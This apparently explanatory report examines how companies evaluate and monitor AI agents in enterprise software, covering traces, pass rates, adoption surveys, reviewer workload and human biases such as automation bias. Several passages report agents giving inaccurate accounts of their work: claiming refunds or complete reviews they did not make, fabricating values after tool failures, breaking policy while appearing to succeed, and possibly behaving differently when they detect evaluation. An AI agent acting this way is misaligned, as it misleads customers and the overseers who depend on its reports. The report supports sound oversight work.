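# Scaling human evaluation of AI agents deployed in enterprise software

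## What a deployed agent is and what it means to evaluate one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and business applications. Companies deploy agents in software that their staff and customers already use, to issue refunds, sort incident reports or prepare insurance paperwork. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often it does this work acceptably and what goes wrong when it doesn't. A supervisor can evaluate a single agent by reading its work, but this becomes difficult when dozens of agents finish more work in a day than one person could read in a month.

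A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can make tool calls, which are requests to another program to fetch data or take an action. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software around it carries out the request, and the result returns to the model as text. This loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls and writes a final answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives the example of an agent completing a financial transaction on a user's behalf.

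Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software around the model the harness and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. If a team swaps the model, rewords its instructions or adds a tool, the earlier evaluation results are for a different agent.

An assistant gives an answer but leaves any action to a person. It may draft a reply to an angry customer, for example, but a person reads the draft and sends it, so the assistant's user is also its reviewer. The research firm Gartner (2025) says that assistants depend on human input and agents largely do not, and it calls the habit of labeling assistants as agents "agentwashing". A task-specific agent does one kind of work from start to finish. An agent embedded in an application runs inside a program such as a helpdesk or accounting system and works with its records. Gartner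 forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include embedded, task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. One agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another helps software engineers triage incidents. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the sequence of work in advance, which helps with evaluation because a reviewer can compare each run against that sequence.

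### One run of a refund agent

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from request to result. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The shop's refund agent queries the order database, which shows that the kettle cost $80 and was delivered 12 days ago. The agent then fetches the refund policy, which gives customers 30 days to ask for a refund and requires a photo of the damage for anything above $50. The order qualifies, so the agent calls the payment system to send $80 to the original card, receives a reference number, and tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

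The trace is the record of those steps: messages, tool calls, results and final output.

| Step | What the trace records | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, photo and account | Whether the agent dealt with what the customer asked for |
| Order lookup | The call to the order database and the details it returned | Whether this is the right order and the right customer |
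| Policy check | The call that fetched the policy, and the policy text | Whether the agent fetched the rule and the order meets it |
| Payment | The amount and card in the call, and the payment system's response | Whether the amount is right and the payment went through |
| Reply | The message to the customer | Whether it agrees with everything above |

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) similarly divides a flight rebooking into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user. It checks whether the agent's statements match the data it retrieved, and whether the agent did what it told the customer it had done. It also checks both the statements and the actions against the policy.

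Some companies cannot make these comparisons. When an agent comes with purchased software, the vendor may hold much of the record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who could not see what third-party applications would do with the organisation's data.

### When the reply looks right and the run is wrong

If the agent skips the policy check, it still looks up the order, pays the refund, and sends the customer the same message. The amount is right if the kettle arrived 12 days ago, but if it arrived 45 days ago, the shop has paid a refund it did not owe. In both cases, only the trace shows that the policy call is missing.

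Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success when it reaches the correct end state but violates policy along the way. They tested three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks with known correct results, and had a language model check each full transcript against the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. The researchers then read all 131 of the airline cases and confirmed 124. Some violations were skipped checks, and many were false statements about the rules or the data.

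An outcome test can miss an agent's mistakes, as one airline case shows. A customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

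The payment step can fail just as quietly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a false success when the agent says it has completed an action, such as refunding the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. On the successor to τ-bench, false successes made up 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. A little over a fifth of the runs failed, so about one run in ten overall was a false success. In telecom tasks, false successes made up only 3% of failures. Advani's possible explanation is that the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. A customer waiting for a refund cannot check until the card statement arrives.

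Whether an agent reports a tool failure honestly depends heavily on what the tool returns. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response explicitly stated that it had failed, the agents reported the failure honestly. A payment system that returns an empty result instead of an error is therefore itself a risk.

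Even with more recent models, an agent's statement that it did something is weak evidence that it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the trace. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. The researchers chose demanding tasks and warn against applying their rates to all agent work; a refund, for example, is a much shorter job than a security audit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counted 679 reports (10.3%) of agents giving a false account of their actions.

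### The pass rate, and a company that does not know its own

An agent's pass rate is the share of its runs that a competent human reviewer would judge acceptable, and its failure rate is the remaining share. A competent reviewer knows the refund policy, reads the trace as well as the reply, and can check the payment system. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for the same reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

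The agent gave the kettle's owner the right refund without checking the policy, so evaluators must decide whether the skipped check counts as a failure. Anthropic advises against testing for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw, and prefers to grade what the agent produced. The findings of Cao and colleagues conflict with this advice. For refunds, a company can reduce the conflict by letting the agent choose its route while requiring the few steps it would demand of an employee. The policy check could be one of those steps, because an agent that skips it is right only as long as the incoming orders happen to qualify. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent takes this approach, requiring a processed refund, an identity check, an amount of at most $100 and a confirmation to the customer.

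A hypothetical company has 40 task-specific agents. Each completes 500 runs a day, for a total of 20,000, and a person needs six minutes to review one run properly. One of them, the refund agent, has a true pass rate of 95%, so on an average day 25 of its 500 runs fail.

The company does not know this figure. It has 500 polite replies, a few complaints, and a payment ledger in which a refund paid in error looks the same as one the customer was owed. Finding all 25 failures in one day of one agent's work would take 50 hours of reading.

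### Where human judgement can enter

The company can use a person's judgement in three places: before an action, after a run, and in the criteria that software applies.

A person can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The refund agent does everything up to the payment call, then waits while someone looks at the proposed refund. At one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the agent recommends a response to a system fault, and engineers carry it out. Approval lets a person stop a bad refund, which a later review could only discover. But every action that needs approval takes staff time and makes the customer wait. An approver who sees only the agent's summary can also repeat its mistakes, as the colleague who received the "Gold member" error would have.

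Reviewing finished runs comes too late to stop a payment, but it shows the company how often failures happen and what they look like. Because no customer is waiting for the verdict, the reviewer can read a small sample of runs and use it to estimate failures across all of them. Anthropic notes that this kind of review is slow, that its coverage is uneven, and that reviewers get tired or apply different standards.

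People can also write criteria for an acceptable run that software then applies to every run. Someone can write "no refund above $50 without a photo" in a few minutes, and a program can check it on all 500 runs a day. Vaguer criteria, such as whether the agent explained its decision clearly, can go to a model judge, a language model that passes or fails each run. Anthropic wants the people closest to the users and the product, including salespeople and customer-success managers, to help write the criteria. Its standard for a good test task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

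A written criterion still relies on a person's judgement, made once and in advance. It therefore covers only the failures somebody thought of, and people have to read runs to find the others.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Before release, the company can run the agent on a fixed set of tasks whose correct results it knows, such as an order that is 45 days old, a missing photo, or a customer who asks for more than the purchase price. Mistakes do no harm at this stage, and the team can repeat the whole set after every change. Monitoring starts once the agent is live. Rao and colleagues, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use "monitoring" for any type of measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation.

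An agent that does well in testing may not do as well in live work. Even an unchanged agent can handle the same request differently each time, so a case that goes wrong one time in twenty will usually pass a single test. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in live use.

Conditions change after an agent is tested. Customers send requests that the test didn't include, such as a refund for half of a bundle bought with a gift card. Vendors also replace the underlying model. Pan and colleagues found a team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break the agent's workflow. A more capable model is not necessarily better at a job whose instructions were tuned to its predecessor. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues also described the strain of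 checking the new features that vendors keep adding to AI products already in use.

The data an agent uses can become wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent. A shop might extend its return window to 60 days for the holidays without updating the policy text that the agent fetches, or its order database might start storing the dispatch date in the field that used to hold the delivery date. In either case, a refund agent that passed every test in October still replies courteously but starts refusing refunds that customers are owed in December.

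A test is easy to mark because its writer already knows the right answer, such as that the 45-day-old order must not get a refund. Monitoring deals with real requests, for which nobody has worked out the answer in advance. Anthropic counts the lack of known answers among the drawbacks of production monitoring, along with the fact that problems reach users before the company hears of them. Logs and dashboards don't contain the refund agent's 95%, so the company can only estimate it from runs that somebody has judged.

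## How many agents companies are forecast to run, and how many they run now

The hypothetical company's 40 agents could be a lot or very few, depending on the published estimate. Gartner (2026) estimates that the average company in the global Fortune 500 had fewer than 15 agents in 2025 and forecasts more than 150,000 by 2028. Genpact, which runs business processes for other firms, has 180 agents in production in its own operations, according to *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026). Such figures differ in large part because people define "agent" differently and sometimes count something else.

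### The forecasts

In August 2025, Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. It revised the press release on September 5. The headline and opening sentence give a flat 40%, but a later passage has "up to 40%", so a result of 20% would be consistent with the later wording but not with the headline. In Gartner's best-case projection, agents could generate about 30% of enterprise application software revenue by 2035, or more than $450 billion, compared with 2% in 2025.

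Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast that 33% of enterprise software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. The August forecast gave a higher share and a date about two years sooner than the June one. The same analyst, Anushree Verma, spoke for Gartner in both releases, but neither explains the change. Either Gartner became much more optimistic over the summer, or "agentic AI" and "task-specific agents" mean different things.

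The forecast's deadline is less than a month away, and Gartner has published no count of applications to test it against. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* gives the nearest figures, reporting that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. Because these are shares of organisations, they can't confirm or refute a forecast about applications.

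An 80% figure attributed to Gartner is not reliable enough to use. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Adoption 2026* (2026), a company blog post, cites Gartner for the claim that 80% of enterprise applications shipped or updated in early 2026 contain an agent, up from 33% in 2024. But another Digital Applied post calls the 80% a prediction for the end of 2026. The 33% also contradicts Gartner's own 2024 figure of under 1%, and may be a garbled version of its forecast for 2028.

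The forecast of 150,000 agents per company implies a ten-thousandfold rise in three years. This is easier to believe if most of them are small agents that employees make for themselves, such as one that files a salesperson's meeting notes. Alongside the forecast, Gartner advised IT leaders to set rules on who may build and share agents and to look for agents that staff use without permission, which suggests that most would be of this kind. A company with 150,000 employees would reach the forecast with one agent per employee, and few of those agents would resemble one that issues refunds. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for their agents, but it did not publish the sample size or the wording of the question.

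Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Adoption could still be rapid. Verma described most of the projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept, so many of the cancelled ones may never have handled a real customer. A company can also drop its own project and still receive an agent in the next update to its accounting software.

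A smaller number of agents is not necessarily a bad sign. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) reported that Adobe, Salesforce, Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan were learning that agents pay off with fewer, more targeted deployments.

### What companies report

Results vary widely across surveys published in 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026*, an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The accounting and advisory firm KPMG surveys American business leaders every quarter, most recently in *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). Genpact published its result under the headline *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026).

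| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Chief information officers and technology executives | Their organisation has deployed agents | 17% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at organisations with revenue under $1 billion | Their organisation is scaling agents in at least one business function | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | The same | 40% |
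| KPMG | 204 US leaders at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Their organisation is deploying agents | 53% |
| Genpact | 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Their organisation has agents in production | 79% |

Company size explains some of the range. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. They gave respondents a fairly strict definition of an agent as something that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by itself.

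Their 40% is still weak evidence about agents like the one that issues refunds, because it counts any organisation that is scaling agents in at least one function. That function may well be software engineering, since 31% of respondents at large organisations report scaling coding agents. Across organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents report scaling agents in any single function.

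Mills reports that only 20% of Genpact's respondents used agents broadly and consistently. The rest of the 79% had them in some functions (32%) or only in isolated uses (27%). Elena Christopher, who led the research, told Mills that respondents could have counted chatbots or copilots, which are assistants that work alongside an employee, as agents. *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Genpact's announcement set no detailed threshold for "in production".

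Estimates of broad use agree much more closely. Genpact's figure is 20%, and about two in ten of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents report scaling agents across their whole organisation. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people about AI of any kind and found that 22% of organisations had scaled it across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The samples differ, so the agreement may be partly chance. Still, it is safer to conclude that about a fifth of companies use agents widely than that four-fifths have them.

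Answers to the looser question varied widely in KPMG's earlier surveys. The share of leaders who reported deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. It then fell to 26% in the fourth, according to KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), and rose to 54% in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). Actual deployment at large companies probably did not swing this much, which suggests that the question is an unreliable measure of it.

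Steve Chase, KPMG's vice chair for AI, partly attributed the fall to leaders adopting "more sophisticated definitions" of a true agent. The survey also had only 130 respondents, so chance alone could shift the result by seven or eight points in either direction, even if KPMG had picked them at random. Some of the later rise may be real, since the share still piloting agents dropped from 62% to 30%. But respondents decide for themselves what counts as an agent and when a pilot becomes a deployment.

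Companies' plans are even weaker evidence. More than 60% of organisations told Gartner they expected to deploy agents within two years, but survey respondents have been badly wrong about AI before. In the 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked in 2026 what had happened, 14% reported a decline.

### Relabeled assistants

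Vendors can raise the number of agents by renaming their existing AI assistants. Gartner expected most enterprise applications to include an assistant by the end of 2025, so renaming them all would push the share of applications with "agents" past 40% without changing what the software does.

This renaming is called agentwashing. In its June 2025 release, Gartner also applies the term to chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a scripted series of steps) rebranded as agents. Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents are real agent vendors. The release doesn't include a list of the 130 or Gartner's method for reaching that number, so the estimate is best read as an analyst's judgement that most of the market is mislabeled.

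A loose definition inflates survey results as well. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business applications. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying "some form of AI agents" or had already deployed them, but only 15% were considering piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Relabeling cannot explain the whole difference, because an agent need not be fully autonomous. The refund agent would still be an agent if a person had to approve each payment.

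A company can ignore the label and ask whether the software can change a record, move money or contact someone without a person taking the last step. If it can't, its users already review its work, and the company gains little by adding it to a list of agents to monitor. Leaving out software that can do these things is more dangerous. For example, if a routine update lets a helpdesk "assistant" send its own replies, the assistant will need monitoring, but nobody will think to add it to the list.

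### Applications, companies and agents are different units

Even if the labels were accurate, the figures could not be compared. Suppose a company uses 200 applications and vendors have built agents into 80 of them, or 40%, the share Gartner forecast. If staff have switched on the agents in only five, the agents in the other 75 produce no work to review.

Gartner's 17% is a share of companies, so a company with one agent counts as much as a company with 150,000. The share could therefore stop growing while the amount of work agents do grew a hundredfold.

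The number of agents a company runs depends on how its engineers divide up a job. If the refund agent's developers split it into three agents that pass each case along, the company would have 42 agents instead of 40, but the same number of refund requests. This kind of division is becoming more common. Gartner expects a third of agent implementations to combine agents with different skills by 2027, and KPMG found that the share of organisations coordinating several agents across their workflows doubled in one quarter, from 9% to 18%.

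### Who publishes the figures

Every organisation behind these figures sells something to companies that are adopting agents. Gartner sells research and advice to executives and technology vendors. In the release with the 40% forecast, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to set their agent strategy or risk falling behind, and pointed its clients to further reports. It published the forecast of 150,000 agents with six steps for managing them. But Gartner doesn't always have an incentive to publish high numbers, because clients also pay for warnings, such as the one about cancelled projects.

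McKinsey and KPMG advise companies on AI. Genpact calls itself "the Agentic Operations company", and the Newsweek article by Mills opens with a notice for a webinar that Genpact sponsored.

A survey by a firm with a commercial interest can still be accurate, but that interest can affect which results the firm questions. When KPMG's deployment figure fell to 26%, the firm wrote that the number did not reflect what it was seeing among leading companies. When the figure rose to 54%, KPMG announced that deployment had crossed "the tipping point", though the rise needed an explanation too.

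Buyers have less reason to overstate how well agents work, and many are disappointed. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Agents that fall short in this way may still do a great deal of work that somebody should check.

### Runs and stakes

The amount of evaluation work depends on the number of runs. The hypothetical company's 40 agents make 20,000 runs a day. A second company with 4,000 agents that employees built for themselves, each used five times a day, would also have 20,000 daily runs. A survey would count a hundred times as many agents at the second company.

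One busy process can generate more runs than hundreds of small agents. Mills describes an electrical supplies distributor that processes about 3.5 million invoices a year, where Genpact introduced agents to extract the data and match it to purchase orders. If each invoice took one run, the agents would make about 9,600 runs a day, nearly half the hypothetical company's total.

The stakes of a run, meaning how much a bad one can cost, vary even more than the number of runs. If each of the refund agent's 25 daily failures were an $80 refund the shop did not owe, the shop would lose $2,000 a day. Suppose another agent updates suppliers' bank details ten times a day. One fraudulent change could send a $50,000 payment to a thief, as much as the refund agent would lose in 25 days. The second agent makes a fiftieth as many runs but may deserve more of the reviewers' attention.

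TCS (2026), an IT services company, surveyed executives in 25 countries and found that 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas. Most of the others may still require a person's approval, although the 10% excludes companies that have dropped it in only one department, such as refunds. Gartner forecasts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. This comes closer to measuring work than a count of agents does, but it counts a decision about a meeting time the same as one about an insurance claim.

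To plan its reviews, a company needs to know how many runs each agent makes in a day and the most that one bad run could cost. It can get the first from its logs and the second by asking the people who would have to fix the mistake.

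## How people check agents today, and why they cannot check every run

Most teams with agents in live use rely on people to check the work. The fullest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey of people who build agents. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main survey findings on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. They gathered the data between April and November 2025, so the answers describe agents built on models that are now more than a year old.

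### What teams reported

Respondents could name several ways of evaluating an agent. Human checking was the most common, at 74%, and included confirmation by a domain expert, an operator or the agent's user that the output was correct. Model judges came next at 52%, followed by rule-based checks at 42%. About three-quarters of the respondents with a model judge also had people checking. In the interviews, every team with a model judge also had people checking, and some teams sent experts the runs on which the judge was least confident.

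Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people. Even for a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 86%. The respondents were instead recruited through a summit and an online course at UC Berkeley, where many of the researchers work, and through a developers' meetup and social media. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks. People who take a course on agents may well check their agents more carefully than the average company does.

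Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. They compared versions of their agents on live users, asked experts for feedback and watched the agents in production. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four built theirs from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams in regulated fields said they spent months collecting and labeling data. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

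Teams fall back on human reviewers partly because few jobs give a quick signal of success. Teams can quickly compile and test a coding agent's work, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may come to light only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

Teams also limit how many steps an agent can take alone. Among the 60 respondents who answered, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. An agent can still finish a task within such a limit before a person checks it. The refund agent dealt with the cracked kettle in four steps, so a ten-step limit would let it pay out before anybody looked.

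### The hours it would take to read everything

The hypothetical company's 40 agents complete 20,000 runs a day. Reading them all at six minutes each would take 2,000 hours. A reviewer who manages six productive hours a day can read 60 runs, so the company would need about 333 reviewers.

Six minutes is a realistic estimate of the time a person needs to check one run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which employees of a large technology firm judged finished runs by an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In one experiment, 12 people saw the original trace along with one of three kinds of summary. They took 6.5 minutes a run with the two quicker summaries and 8.7 minutes with the slowest, including time spent thinking aloud and writing down their reasons. In a later experiment, which used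 a timer that turned red after five minutes, another 12 people took just under four minutes a run and judged about three-quarters of the runs correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so approving every run would have scored 50%.

The total changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Time spent on each run | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes, close to the timed experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 1,333 | 222 |
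| 6 minutes | 2,000 | 333 |
| 8.7 minutes, their slowest average | 2,900 | 483 |
| 6 minutes for most runs, 30 minutes for the longest tenth | 2,800 | 467 |
| 6 minutes by each of two reviewers | 4,000 | 667 |

A few long traces can take up much of the day. In the fourth row, a tenth of the runs account for more than a third of the hours. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied work through more than 20 subtasks, and a reviewer may have to follow each one to find the source of a wrong figure.

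Some runs also need a reviewer the company can't easily hire. Suppose two of the 40 agents prepare insurance approval requests to save clinicians time. Only a clinician can judge these requests, and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking the two agents' 1,000 daily runs would take 333 hours, the full working day of 56 clinicians.

Checking every run can defeat the purpose of deploying an agent. In the survey, 80% of respondents said they had deployed agents to raise productivity, and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on a task. A six-minute check uses up only a tenth of the time saved on a task that would take a person an hour, but three-quarters of the time saved on a refund that a support worker could issue in eight minutes.

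### Rare failures are easy to miss

Even 333 reviewers would probably not give the company an accurate failure rate. The refund agent fails in 5% of its runs, so a reviewer who reads 60 runs encounters about three failures. People are worse at spotting things that appear this rarely. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage.

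*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% in experiments that made the target rarer and changed nothing else. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The main explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target, while their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices, so professional training doesn't solve the problem.

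Missed failures make an agent look better than it is. If reviewers missed 40% of the refund agent's 25 daily failures and raised no false alarms, they would report 15. The company would then believe the agent's pass rate is 97% when it is actually 95%.

Having several people judge each run may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

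If three reviewers each independently give the right answer with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. The students correctly identified 48.9% of the cancerous cells, so a vote of three would be right about 48.4% of the time, and larger groups would do worse. Voting corrects random mistakes, but these students shared a tendency to answer "non-cancerous". When 25% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals did better and voting reduced the misses.

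These experiments used images, so the effect may not be as strong for people reading traces. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Reviewers of agent runs rarely get this feedback, but the students in the cell experiment didn't get it during the main task either. The experimenters had told them how rare the cancerous cells would be, and a reviewer who has read thousands of acceptable refunds also knows that bad ones are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. If difficulty matters in the same way for traces, reviewers would still notice an $800 refund on an $80 kettle but might overlook a missing policy check.

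One remedy is to mix known failures into the reviewer's work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only 10% of screens. Adding screens known to contain a T, and telling the students afterwards whether they had found it, raised detection on the real screens. However, detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. A company that planted runs with wrong refund amounts might therefore get better at catching wrong amounts without catching more false statements to customers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

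Epping and colleagues also tested two changes on a commercial platform where people label medical images. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real work but raised them to 50% of the images that came with feedback. They also asked some workers for a probability instead of a yes or no. Both changes led workers to miss fewer cancerous cells. A company could do the same for refunds by training reviewers on a set of runs in which half are failures, then asking them how likely each new run is to be a failure.

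### Plausible work persuades reviewers

A person who reviews an agent's run starts with the agent's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can make even specialists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced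 radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Refund failures are often of this kind, because the amount matches the order and the mistake lies in a condition of the policy.

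Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong flagged fewer errors than those who could just click "incorrect". They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though it was worth only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. If reviewers must write an explanation for every failure but not for a pass, they have a small reason to pass doubtful runs.

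Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing pathology samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). In another 29 cases, correct advice led them to fix their own mistake. The 560 cases include those in which the AI was right, so the 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, but the effect was still far smaller than among the radiologists.

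The choice of reviewers may explain much of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no automation bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. A support worker who knows the refund policy and has to answer for mistakes is probably less likely to accept an agent's error than an online worker paid by the task.

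An agent's trace can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a summary of the agent's steps as a flowchart, compared with 65% when the summary was a checklist of requirements for the answer. The experiment was small and the two summaries came with different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

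The researchers then built an interface that linked such a checklist to the trace. It helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their average confidence in these mistaken verdicts was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. A company that buys a better tool for reading traces should therefore measure how many failures its reviewers catch, because they can become faster and more confident without catching more.

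### Attention fades when the work looks good

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. But research on automation has long found that people who supervise a reliable system monitor it less, lose track of what it is doing and find it harder to step in.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it, question the agent and take as long as they liked, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 undetected defects (39%).

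Participants rarely suspected a problem. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the figures don't prove that slower reading finds more defects, but they suggest that a company can't get a careful review by setting a short time limit.

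A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group was just six people, and across all task orders an earlier visible failure made no difference, so a larger experiment is needed to test this finding. It fits what regular AI users told the researchers in interviews. One began by examining the system's work but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

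Seeing their own mistakes may have helped participants. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had fared, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the rise. Feedback worsened the low-prevalence effect in the visual searches, but there it mostly confirmed that nothing was present, whereas in the programming experiment it showed many participants that they had missed something. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the usual bias, leaving them too ready to report a target. A company could show reviewers the failures they overlooked instead of a score that is high mainly because most runs are fine.

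*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks, so the findings above may not fully apply to workplaces. An employee who has reviewed one agent's refunds for six months knows the policy better than a study participant who judges eight web searches in an hour, but has also seen far more acceptable runs in a row.

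### Reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure

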